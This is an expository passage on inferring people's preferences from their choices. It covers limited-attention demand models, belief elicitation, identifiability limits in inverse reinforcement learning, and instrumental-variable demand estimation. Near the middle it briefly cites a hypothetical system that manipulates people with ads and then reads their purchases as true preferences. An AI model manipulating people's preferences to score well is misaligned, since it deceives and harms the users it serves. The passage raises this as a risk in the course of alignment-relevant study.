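*What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) presents a method that allows prices and other attributes to affect both attention and value, without requiring a variable that affects only attention.

Suppose everyone weighed both A and B, and an extra dollar on the price lowered the value of either option by the same amount, so there were no income effects. A $1 increase in either option's price would then make the people who preferred it by less than a dollar switch to the other. For small price changes, the group leaving A and the group leaving B would be the same size, because both consist of people who were almost indifferent. The effect of B's price on demand for A would therefore equal the effect of A's price on demand for B.

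Now suppose A is an insurance plan that renews automatically. A fraction μ of customers are "awake" and compare the plans, while the rest keep A without thinking about it. A higher price for A wakes some of them up. If P* denotes shares among those who are awake, then

P(B) = μ · P*(B)

P(A) = (1 − μ) + μ · P*(A).

When B's price rises, only awake customers respond. When A's price rises, awake customers respond by the same amount, but some other customers also wake up and choose B. Subtracting one effect from the other leaves

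∂P(B)/∂p_A − ∂P(A)/∂p_B = (∂μ/∂p_A) · P*(B).

Dividing by P(B) turns the right-hand side into the proportional change in μ. Everything on the left can be estimated from choices and prices.

Suppose 25% of customers are awake and 40% of those choose B, so B's share is 10%. Raising B's price by $10 moves 0.6% of all customers to A, while raising A's price by $10 moves 1.4% to B. Dividing the difference of 0.8 percentage points by B's 10% share gives 8%, so the analyst can conclude that a $10 increase in A's price raises the number of awake customers by 8%.

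That could mean an increase from 25% to 27%, or from 50% to 54%, so finding the level of attention takes another assumption. The analyst could assume that everyone would be attentive if A became expensive enough, then work backward from that point by adding up the proportional changes. Alternatively, the analyst could assume that μ follows a logistic curve, in which case it is enough to measure the effect of a price increase at two prices for A. If a $10 increase raises μ by 8% at the original price and by 5.4% when A costs $100 more, the only logistic curve that fits has 25% of people attentive at the lower price and 49% at the higher one. Dividing B's original 10% share by 25% gives the correct 40%. This answer depends on the curve having the right shape, including at prices nobody has charged.

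Abaluck and Adams-Prassl extend the argument to people who notice only some of the options even when they look beyond the default. With a default and nine alternatives, there are 45 differences between pairs of price effects but only 10 unknown effects of price on attention, so researchers can test whether the model fits.

The method can't detect inattention that doesn't respond to prices, because it produces no asymmetry. An example is one explanation for the 70% share, in which a fixed 40% of users saw only A. The method could also attribute asymmetry to inattention when it has another cause. For instance, a price increase may matter more to people who are already close to their budget. The standard version also assumes that unrecorded influences on attention are unrelated to unrecorded influences on taste. This assumption would fail if enthusiasts were more likely both to notice a product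 and to like it.

### A laboratory test

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the method on 149 Yale students, who made 50 choices each from random selections of ten products sold at the university bookstore. The researchers randomized the prices and made expensive products more likely to appear on the screen. They then tried to recover both attention and preferences without using the record of which products had appeared.

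| Effect of a $1 higher price | Actual options recorded | All ten options assumed | Options inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the value of a product | −0.173 | −0.054 | −0.196 or −0.157 |
| On the log odds of appearing | 0.15 | not estimated | 0.137 or 0.133 |

The last column gives results from two ways of fitting the model. Assuming that students had seen all ten products put their price sensitivity at less than a third of its true value, because expensive products had been easier to find. In the computer market Goeree studied, the same assumption made buyers look too sensitive to price. Since the error can go in either direction, it has no simple correction.

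Rarely shown products also looked unpopular. The product that students valued most at equal prices ranked sixth when the analysis assumed that all ten products were always available. The attention model ranked it first or second, depending on the fitting method, though with a wide margin of error.

The students' tastes were real, but the researchers chose what appeared on the screen using the same kind of rule their model assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can work when its account of attention is right. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) provides some support for separating attention from taste. In its experiment, changing how much effort it took to consider the options changed people's attention, but there was no significant change in their preferences.

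### Inattention in Medicare

In Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance program for older people, 93.7% of the 79,286 people in Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's sample kept the previous year's plan. Their decisions to switch were almost three times as sensitive to their own plan's premium as to the premiums of alternatives. A model that assumed everyone considered all the plans attributed this inertia to a switching cost of $1,224, the cost of getting used to a new plan. In a model that allowed for people not considering alternatives, the estimated switching cost fell to $287, and only an estimated 15% of people considered any alternative in a given year.

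These explanations have different implications for a "smart default", which would move people to the cheapest plan unless they opted out. If people were fully attentive, everyone would switch back and the policy would achieve nothing. If their attention were limited, 96% of those moved would stay in the new plan. They would save an average of $286, almost the same as the switching cost, and the overall benefit, including risk protection and plan quality, would average $46. Moving only the 24% of people whose savings exceeded the switching cost would be worth $479 to each of them.

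The benefit of the targeted policy remained positive, at $89, even if it made everyone attentive and doing so cost each person $200. But nobody had tried the policy, and the simulation held premiums fixed, although insurers would probably adjust them. The researchers also chose which parts of the estimated preferences should count toward welfare. For instance, they treated any weight people put on deductibles beyond their effect on costs as a mistake.

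Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also used their method to test assumptions from earlier work on Medicare, including that age affects attention but not preferences. They rejected those assumptions, although models that relied on them gave similar estimates of attention.

### When a robot assumes the wrong options

Freedman and colleagues studied the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Their simulated person demonstrates the best route available to them across a grid containing a goal and patches of lava. The robot then infers the person's rewards using the softmax rule, but assumes a different set of routes was available. If the person picks a route outside that assumed set, the mistake is obvious, so the study covers only cases where the chosen route is in the set.

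The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, and each row averages 24 simulated cases. The "best route" is the best one in either set.

| Could the person take the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the real ones | 0.04 |
| Yes | All the real ones, plus others | −0.04 |
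| Yes | Some of the real ones, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All the real ones, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the real ones, plus others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the robot often behaved the same way despite its mistake. The first two rows cancel exactly because, if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. This result doesn't apply to a designer whose mistakes tend to go in one direction, such as overestimating what people notice.

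The average loss in the last row is high largely because of a few very bad cases, with a maximum loss of 24.7. In these cases the robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose someone who dislikes lava can choose only between routes with 5 and 6 patches of it, and picks the one with 5. The robot wrongly thinks the other route had 1 patch. It starts out thinking each patch is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the person. After applying the softmax rule, it is 98% confident that the person likes lava. If it knew which routes were available, it would be 73% confident that the person dislikes lava.

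Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a larger set of options when in doubt, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. That would not help much in this example. A robot that considered all three routes would still assign a 94% probability to the person liking lava, because it would still assume the person had rejected the route with 1 patch. The peanut shopper's case is similar because the robot's list includes everything the shopper noticed plus a better option.

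### What to record

Some kinds of feedback avoid most of this problem. When a person compares two responses from an AI system, for example, the options are known to be those two responses. With demonstrations, purchases and clicks, someone has to record or guess what else the person could have chosen.

To learn from clicks, a service should log every item it displayed, including the ones nobody clicked, along with their order and their prices at the time. It should also record which option was the default, what was out of stock and how far down the page the user scrolled. In the Yale experiment, the margin of error on the effect of price was about seven times as large without the record of what students had seen, so matching the precision of the full record would have taken roughly fifty times as many choices.

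These logs do not record what people noticed. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating even eye-tracking data as a predictor of attention instead of a direct measure of it. Randomizing the order and prices of options for some users would help estimate attention, and the log should record whether users knew about the randomization. Affordability is harder to record, because a displayed price doesn't show whether the user had the money to pay it.

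## Separating preferences from beliefs and planning errors

Even a complete record of people's options leaves out what they thought would happen if they chose each one. Let p be the chance that users give to item B being good, and let g and b be its values when it is good and when it is bad, with A worth zero. The log odds of choosing B are

p · g + (1 − p) · b.

In the belief version of the 70/30 example, p was 0.38, g was 1 and b was −2, for a total of −0.86. Choices reveal only this total. Someone who thinks B is good 80% of the time but values a bad one at −8.3 would choose the same way. For any belief short of certainty, some value of b fits the data.

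These two kinds of user need different help. Telling them that B is good 80% of the time would persuade many of the pessimists to choose it, but wouldn't change what the others do, because they already know.

### Assuming that beliefs are accurate

Under rational expectations, the analyst can replace p with the observed frequency, which requires no extra data collection. The assumption is plausible for someone like Zurcher, who had seen many engines wear out.

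If the assumption is false, the error ends up in the estimated preferences. An analyst who sees that B is good 80% of the time, and assumes that users know this, will infer that a bad B is worth −8.3 to them instead of −2. The model still fits the choices perfectly, so the analyst cannot detect the error from these data. Suppose the seller then improves B until it is good 90% of the time, and everyone learns this. The analyst will predict that 52% of users pick B, when 67% actually will.

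### Asking people what they expect

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued since the 1990s that economists should ask people how likely they think events are instead of assuming those probabilities. A survey might ask respondents for the percent chance that they will lose their job within a year.

The analyst can use the answers to estimate g and b as well as fill in p, without knowing how often B is actually good. Suppose one group of users gives B a 38% chance of being good and picks it 30% of the time, while another group gives it 60% and picks it 45% of the time. If both groups have the same tastes, the log odds rise by 0.66 when the belief rises by 0.22, so a good B must be worth 3 more than a bad one. Substituting this difference into either group's log odds gives g = 1 and b = −2, the true values.

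But people often round their answers, and some say 50% when they have no idea. If the first group had rounded 38% up to 50%, an analyst who knew that g = 1 would estimate b to be −2.7. Tastes may also differ between the groups. If people who like B also tend to be optimistic about it, the comparison will attribute some of the effect of their tastes to their beliefs. And a survey can cover only a few events. Nobody could have asked Zurcher for the 16,020 transition probabilities in the earlier example, so an analyst would have to ask about a handful and assume a pattern for the rest.

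### Tennis players, whose goal seems obvious

An analyst who already knows the reward can use choices to infer beliefs instead of preferences. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, assumed that professional tennis players want to win the games they serve. They studied whether servers aimed at the receiver's left, right or body.

Good tennis players vary the direction of their serves to avoid being predictable. If neither player can gain by changing strategy, every direction must give the server the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server should use the better one more often. Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances for each score and recent history of serves, and found that they were unequal for most of the elite pairings they studied. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak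 Djokovic from 71% to 92% by choosing better directions, if Djokovic did not adapt.

The researchers then worked out what players would have to believe for their serves to make sense. If Andy Murray was planning over the whole game, his serves to Djokovic implied that he expected to win 58% of his service games, when he actually won 72%. Models in which players think only about the current point or the current serve usually fitted better. Anderson and colleagues still blame mainly mistaken beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses, rather than short-sightedness, because planning just one point ahead with accurate beliefs would have come within about one percentage point of the best possible result.

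I would not put much weight on the size of the gains.

The serve direction that looks best in each situation may do so partly because of luck in the data, and the researchers' check for this drew its simulated errors around the same estimates. The results also depend on accounting for previous serves. When these were ignored, a test of whether each direction was equally likely to win the point found clear differences in only two of the ten pairings. Yet in eight of the ten, a separate test found no clear effect of previous serves on the outcome of a point.

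The method also depends on having the right goal. Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same public database to study a different decision, which is how much risk to take. A safer serve lands in more often but is easier to return. Earlier work had found that players do not quite maximize their chance of winning the point, and treated this as inefficiency. Dupuy assumes instead that players make no mistakes but may enjoy winning a point through a rally. In this model, a player maximizes

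(chance of winning the point) + δ × (chance of winning it through a rally),

where δ measures the enjoyment. The estimate of δ was positive for 119 of 151 players, and clearly so for 76 of them. Without this taste, players would serve more aggressively, and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open would rise by $33,000, or 13.5%.

Dupuy argues that tennis players serve cautiously because they enjoy rallies. If so, a coach who changes how they serve earns them money but takes away something they enjoy, whereas if cautious serving is a mistake, correcting it does them a favor. As evidence, Dupuy notes that top players spend about 90% of their training time on rallies, although servers win about 45% of their points with serves that don't come back. But players may believe that rallies need more practice. A player who dreads missing both serves would also serve cautiously, and the model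 would count that caution as enjoyment of rallies.

### When the planning rule is unknown too

Anderson and colleagues assumed a reward and inferred the errors from it. Dupuy instead inferred the reward, by assuming there were no errors. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can learn without making assumptions about either the reward or the errors.

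They model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, which is a list of what the person does in every state. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for pairs that could have produced it, meaning those with p(R) = π.

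Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is short:

1. Pick any reward function R, however strange.
2. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always returns π.
3. Give this planner R. It returns π, so the pair fits the behavior perfectly.

Since R could have been any reward function, behavior alone rules none out. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function, so behavior alone also rules out very few planners.

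An observer who knows this little about the rewards also has no policy that rules out a large loss. Suppose a machine must choose between two actions whose rewards could be anything from −1 to 1. If it picks one, that action may be worth −1 and the other 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the worst expected loss to 1, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy risks at least half of the largest possible loss.

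Preferring simple explanations does not eliminate the absurd planner in the proof. The table shows why, using a simplified Zurcher who always replaces an engine above a certain mileage. The last column shows what a machine would do if it maximized the inferred reward.

| Explanation | Reward | Planner | What the machine would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Low costs are good | Plans ahead, with some mistakes | Cut costs |
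| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Produces Zurcher's behavior whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Greedy | 1 for doing what Zurcher does, 0 otherwise | Takes the highest immediate reward | Copy Zurcher, including his mistakes |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing what Zurcher does, 0 otherwise | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Do the opposite of Zurcher |
| Reversed | High costs are good | The sensible planner, applied to the opposite of the reward it receives | Run up costs |

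In the last row, Zurcher wants to waste the company's money, but his planning errors lead him to save it. The two reversals cancel. The planner −p flips the sign of a reward function and then applies p, so applying −p to −R gives p(R), which is π.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a line that applies the planner to the reward turns any program for a compatible pair into a program for π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. Adding a few lines to a program for π turns it into a program for the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so it is almost exactly as simple.

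The sensible pair is probably more complex than the three degenerate ones, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large those mistakes were. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. The sensible pair would have to include the size of this effect for each product and each person. The policy describes what people did, but not how much of it was due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that the sensible pair is more complex as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible".

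Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is shortest, but that would just hide the assumption in the language. Penalizing slow programs does not solve the problem either, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward.

Observing behavior in more environments does not separate preferences from planning errors, although it can help when the planner is known. The sensible and reversed pairs make the same prediction in every environment because the two minus signs cancel. The indifferent planner can also match any new behavior, since the theorem places no limits on what it does in different environments.

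### Assumptions that could rule out the absurd pairs

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as choosing well. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions.

A fairly modest assumption is that in every state, people take the best action more often than any other. This rules out the reversed and anti-greedy pairs, as well as a reward of zero, under which people should not favor any action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that if this assumption holds and every action has some chance of being chosen, an analyst who wrongly assumes a softmax rule will still identify the best actions, given unlimited data.

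But under this assumption, the best action is the most common one, so we can read it off the data without inferring a reward. The assumption also doesn't rule out the greedy pair, which gives no useful guidance in a new environment. And it is false for the users who underrate B, since 70% of them pick the worse item.

Another approach is to learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known, such as chess or tennis, and then use it where the goal is unknown. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. The analyst has to assume some such regularity, because observing how a planner handles one reward function does not otherwise show how it handles another. Knowing a tennis player's false beliefs about an opponent's backhand is unlikely to help much in predicting how that player chooses a pension. According to Skalse and Abate, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried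 learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019 and found significant practical challenges.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience, and how they disappear can reveal a person's preferences. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. Someone who knows the odds has no reason to favor either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But a beginner who gets an apple and repeats the action probably likes apples.

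The observer has to know that the person is learning. One of Giles and Chan's simulations had 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. An observer who treated a learner as an unchanging decision maker barely did better than chance after 181 attempts at the task. Observers who knew the person was learning, but were wrong about one detail of how the person learned, usually did much better.

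*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves upper bounds on the loss of an observer who tries to predict a learner's best action. One result covers a learner whose average loss, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. If the learner's total loss is at most f, an observer who predicts that the learner's latest action is the best one has a total loss of at most f + 1.

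But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is. Someone who values A at 1 will eventually pick A almost every time, whether they value B at 0 or 0.9. The observer can recover these values only if the learner keeps making softmax-style errors even after learning the rewards. The observer can then infer the differences in value from the long-run choice frequencies, and assuming a total for all the rewards fixes their level, much as an anchor action would.

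Both guarantees require the learner to find out what the options are worth. Users who avoid B because they think it is bad may never try it often enough to discover that it is good.

### How much a wrong model of people costs

Every practical method assumes some planner, and the assumption will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which errors are harmless when data are unlimited. Their weaker standard for harmlessness requires the inferred reward to imply the same best behavior as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

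| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best behavior | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | None | The model can't recover the ranking |
| Softmax over the values of acting optimally afterwards | Any, if every action is possible and the best are the most common | Only the amount of randomness |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on entropy |

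None of these models is guaranteed to meet even the weaker standard if the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. For example, suppose someone with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a concert next month. The concert must then be worth 1.11 to them, but an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 will conclude that it is worth 2. If the alternative is a dinner worth 1.5 on the same evening, the person would choose the dinner, but the analyst would choose the concert for them.

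These theorems cover only whether the inferred reward is exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect that a small error in the discount factor would usually do little harm, but they do not prove it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure how large the error in the inferred reward gets.

In the worst case, the inferred reward can be wildly wrong even if a person behaves almost exactly as the model assumes. When actions are continuous, one can construct such a person for any dataset. This person differs from the model only at the precise actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

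Their more hopeful result requires the log of each choice probability to curve downward, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, this means that behavior responds steadily to what people want. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence is zero when the model's choice probabilities are right. If a person takes an action 70% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the divergence is 0.022. With c = 1, the typical error in the reward is then at most about 0.2. With c = 0.01, meaning that behavior barely responds to the reward, the bound rises to about 2.

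The guarantee can also be very loose for people who plan far ahead. With two actions and rewards no larger than 1, assuming a discount factor of 0.9 for someone whose real one is 0.8 only limits the divergence to 20, about 900 times the figure in the last example.

The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people navigating grids who were too impatient or who underestimated the chance of slipping off course. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players and blended it with near-optimal play to create models of varying accuracy. Blends closer to the players' behavior gave better estimates of the pad's location.

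This shows that a better model of people can lead to better inferences, but the task was unusually easy. The unknown reward was a single number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the right model would identify it. They could also build an accurate model of the players because they knew where the players were trying to land. An analyst who doesn't know what people want couldn't build such a model to blend in.

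### Whether there is anything stable to recover

All of these methods assume that people have preferences before anyone observes their choices. A deeper objection is that people often construct preferences as they choose, in response to how the choice is presented. If seeing a random number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, it is unclear which price reflects what the chocolate is worth to them.

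Asking people which of their choices were mistakes does not settle which choices reflect their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after reading an argument for the other choice.

Preferences can also change predictably over time. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising in the next period has a reward of −16, and the benefits one period later have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, giving rewards t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so joining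 and exercising looks better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

Only exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same factor for each period of delay, always avoids such reversals. Skalse and Abate prove that for other kinds of discounting, behavior generally does not reveal enough to identify the best policy. There is also no agreed definition of "best", because a person wants different things before joining the gym and once there. Temptation on media platforms creates a similar conflict.

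If preferences are this easy to change, a machine could also score well by changing them. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

The best answer to the objection is that people can disagree with themselves about some things and be consistent about others. In the gym example, paying for the membership and then going home is worse than never joining, whichever version of the person is right. A helper could act on that without deciding whether the person ought to exercise. More generally, an analyst can keep the comparisons that stay the same however and whenever the options are presented, and treat the rest as undetermined.

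How much this leaves depends on which ways of presenting a choice count. Suppose someone would pay up to $10 for a bottle of wine after thinking of a low number and up to $25 after thinking of a high one. A machine shopping for this person could safely buy at $8 and refuse at $30. At $18 the person would buy only after thinking of the high number, so their behavior doesn't settle what the machine should do, and somebody has to decide which frame of mind should count.

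## How instrumental variables separate preferences from unobserved causes

Even when people have stable preferences and accurate beliefs, a confounder can make their choices misleading about what they prefer. In the classic case, which involves prices, better products usually cost more, and buyers notice kinds of quality that no dataset records, such as how a car feels to drive. Expensive products therefore sell well despite their prices, and buyers seem not to mind paying more.

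### A price effect that disappears

Suppose the average value that buyers place on a product is

u = −P + 2ξ,

where P is the price and ξ is quality that buyers can see but the analyst can't. Each extra unit of price lowers the value by 1. The seller sets the price at

P = Z + ξ,

where Z is the cost of materials. Every quantity here is a difference from the average. Z and ξ are independent, and each has a variance of 1. In the simplest version, each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so there are four equally common kinds of product.

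| Cost of materials (Z) | Hidden quality (ξ) | Price (P) | Value to buyers (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

An analyst who knows only prices and values will find no relationship between them. The most expensive and the cheapest products are both worth zero, and the two in between average zero. A regression of u on P gives cov(u,P)/var(P) = (−1 + 1)/2 = 0. Each extra unit of price comes with half a unit of hidden quality on average, which adds as much value as the price takes away. A shopping assistant that relied on this regression would spend its owner's money as if the owner didn't care about money.

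The cost of materials offers a way out. Products with expensive materials have the same average quality as products with cheap ones, but they cost 2 more on average and are worth 2 less to buyers. Dividing one difference by the other gives −1, the true effect of price. The general formula is

price effect = cov(u,Z) / cov(P,Z),

which here is −1/1.

Z is an instrument. Philip Wright, who had recognized that the pig-iron "demand" curve was a supply curve, proposed using such variables in the 1920s and called them "curve shifters". Angrist and Krueger (2001) think Wright's son Sewall, a geneticist, probably deserves much of the credit.

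### What an instrument has to satisfy

The cost of materials works as an instrument because it meets three conditions:

- **Relevance:** it moves the price. If sellers absorbed every change in cost, cov(P,Z) would be zero and the formula would divide by zero.
- **Exogeneity:** it is unrelated to hidden quality. This would fail if the makers of better products also chose more expensive materials.
- **Exclusion:** it affects what buyers think of the product only through the price. This would fail if buyers liked the expensive materials themselves.

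An analyst can use data to check whether an instrument is relevant. The other conditions involve hidden quality, so the analyst has to argue for them, but it can help to check whether the instrument is related to the aspects of quality that were recorded.

Randomizing the instrument guarantees exogeneity but not exclusion. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, discusses a study that used the US draft lottery to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings. Some men with unlucky lottery numbers may have stayed in school longer to avoid the draft, and the extra schooling could have affected their earnings too.

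Researchers can sometimes detect violations of exclusion in the data. In an experiment that Imbens describes, randomly chosen physicians received a letter encouraging them to vaccinate patients against flu. If the letter affected patients only by getting some of them vaccinated, and put nobody off the vaccine, it could only add people to the vaccinated group. The share of patients who were both vaccinated and hospitalized for flu-related reasons should then be at least as high with the letter as without it. It was 2.11% with the letter and 2.16% without. Chance could easily explain that difference, but a large one in the same direction would have shown that at least one of the two assumptions was false. Passing the test does not prove that the letter had no other effects.

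An analyst with two instruments can also compare the two estimates. If the estimates differ, at least one instrument may be invalid, or both may be valid but have affected different people.

### Storms and the price of fish

Imbens illustrates the method with data Kathryn Graddy collected on one dealer's sales of whiting, a white fish, at New York's Fulton fish market on 111 days in 1991 and 1992. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch, but there is no obvious reason they would change how much whiting people want at a given price. Bad weather on land might keep buyers at home, so an analyst could compare only days with similar weather in the city.

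On stormy days, the log of the price was 0.34 higher on average and the log of the quantity sold was 0.36 lower. Dividing the unrounded quantity difference by the unrounded price difference gives −1.08, so a 1% higher price reduces the quantity buyers want by about 1.1%. An ordinary regression of quantity on price gave −0.54. That estimate reflects both buyers' and sellers' behavior, because on days when many people want fish, both the price and the quantity tend to be high.

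The instrumental variables estimate uses only the price variation that comes from the weather, so it is less precise than the ordinary estimate. The standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.46, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.0 to −0.2. The ordinary estimate of −0.54 is inside that interval, so 111 days of data don't settle whether it is biased. The main reason to distrust it is the economic argument about how markets set prices.

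Two-stage least squares produces the same estimate in a way that extends to harder cases:

1. Regress the price on the instrument, along with any other recorded characteristics, and use the result to predict the price of each product.
2. Regress the value or quantity on the predicted price and the same characteristics.

In the example with four kinds of product, the predicted price is 1 when materials are expensive and −1 when they are cheap. Regressing u on this prediction gives a slope of −1. The bias is gone because the prediction leaves out the part of the price that came from hidden quality. With a single instrument, the result equals the ratio of covariances, but the two-stage version can combine several instruments. The two-stage version can still give a badly wrong answer if the instruments barely affect the price, especially if they are also slightly invalid.

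### From market shares to values

The first example assumed that the analyst knew u, and the fish market had only one product. With many products, the analyst has to work out the values from how many people bought each one.

Steven Berry showed how to do this in 1994. Under the logit formula, a product's average value, compared with buying nothing, is the log of its market share minus the log of the share who bought nothing. If 2% of households buy a certain car and 90% buy no car, the car's average value is ln(0.02/0.90) = −3.8. The same inversion gave the value gap of 0.85 between items A and B. Hidden quality is part of that average value, so the analyst can use the value as u in a two-stage regression.

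Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995), in *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium*, applied this to nearly every car model sold in the United States from 1971 to 1990, with one observation per model per year and 2,217 in total. An ordinary regression gave an effect of −0.089 for a $1,000 price increase. This implied that demand was inelastic for 1,494 observations, meaning that a 1% price increase would lose less than 1% of sales. A profit-maximizing firm should raise such a price, because it would earn more revenue from fewer cars. With instruments, the estimated effect was −0.216, and only 22 observations had inelastic demand.

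This is good evidence that hidden quality had biased the first estimate, but it depends on assuming that car companies set prices sensibly, and nobody ran an experiment to find the true effect. Hidden quality also matters a great deal in this market, since price and the recorded characteristics explained only 39% of the variation in average values.

### The Berry-Levinsohn-Pakes estimator

Instruments did not fix the logit model's other weakness. If a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes have the same market share, the model implies that equal numbers of BMW buyers will switch to each when BMW prices rise. It also implies that every car has nearly the same markup over its production cost, from $4,630 for a BMW to $4,805 for a Chevrolet Cavalier.

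Berry and colleagues therefore let people differ in how much they value size, power, fuel economy and air conditioning, and let sensitivity to price depend on income. Someone who gives up on a BMW probably likes large, powerful cars and will tend to choose another one. With varied tastes, no simple formula turns shares into values, so a computer has to search for them:

1. Guess how widely tastes vary and how strongly price matters to people with different incomes.
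2. Simulate many buyers with those tastes. Starting from a guess at each car's average value, work out what share of them would choose each car.
3. Add ln(actual share) − ln(predicted share) to each car's average value. A car that sold twice as well as predicted gains 0.69. Repeat until the predicted shares match the actual ones. Berry and colleagues prove that this process always converges on a single set of values.
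4. Subtract the part of each value that recorded characteristics explain, which leaves the car's hidden quality. Work out each car's production cost from its price, assuming that firms maximize profit, and find the unexplained part of the cost in the same way.
5. Check how strongly hidden quality and unexplained costs are correlated with the instruments. Go back to the first step with a new guess, and keep the guess that brings these correlations closest to zero.

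A search like this can get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, found that this appears rare when the model is well identified.

The full model gave more believable estimates of substitution. Raising the price of a Mazda 323 by $1,000 increased the market share of the similar Nissan Sentra by 0.7% and had almost no effect on the share of the Lincoln Town Car. In a sample of 1990 car models, estimated markups ranged from $801 for the Mazda to $10,975 for a BMW.

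Demand was also elastic for all 2,217 observations, but this is weak evidence for the estimates because the model requires every car to have a positive production cost, and inelastic demand would imply a negative one for a profit-maximizing firm. It is more reassuring that Berry and colleagues got similar, though much less precise, estimates when they left out the pricing side of the model.

Berry and colleagues used as instruments each car's own characteristics and those of the other cars on sale, totaled separately for the same firm's cars and for rivals' cars. A car with many close rivals can't have a high markup, so it is cheaper for a reason that seems unrelated to its hidden quality. They acknowledge that this relies on the strong assumption that the characteristics analysts can see are unrelated to hidden quality.

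### How many instruments flexible demand needs

The plain logit model needs only one instrument, because its formula determines how every market share responds to every price. In 2014, Berry and Philip Haile showed that without such a formula, an analyst in general needs 2J instruments for J products. For a market with 100 cars, that means 100 instruments that shift prices and another 100 that shift market shares while prices stay the same. Product characteristics can serve as the second set if they are exogenous. The instruments must also vary enough to rule out every wrong demand function, a condition called completeness.

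Surprisingly, instruments for prices are not enough to learn how people respond to prices. Borusyak, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* that the problem remains even if prices are random.

Suppose researchers randomize the prices of tea and coffee across thousands of towns. Some towns have a strong taste for tea and an equal number have a strong taste for coffee, but nobody recorded which. The data show how purchases are distributed across towns at each set of prices, but not how any one town would respond to a price change, because each town has only one set of prices.

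Under one absurd theory, a certain price change swaps everyone's tastes, so tea towns behave like coffee towns and vice versa. Because there are equal numbers of each, the distribution of purchases is the same with or without the swap. The theory fits the data perfectly but makes the wrong prediction for every town with a strong taste for either drink.

### Instruments when firms choose their products

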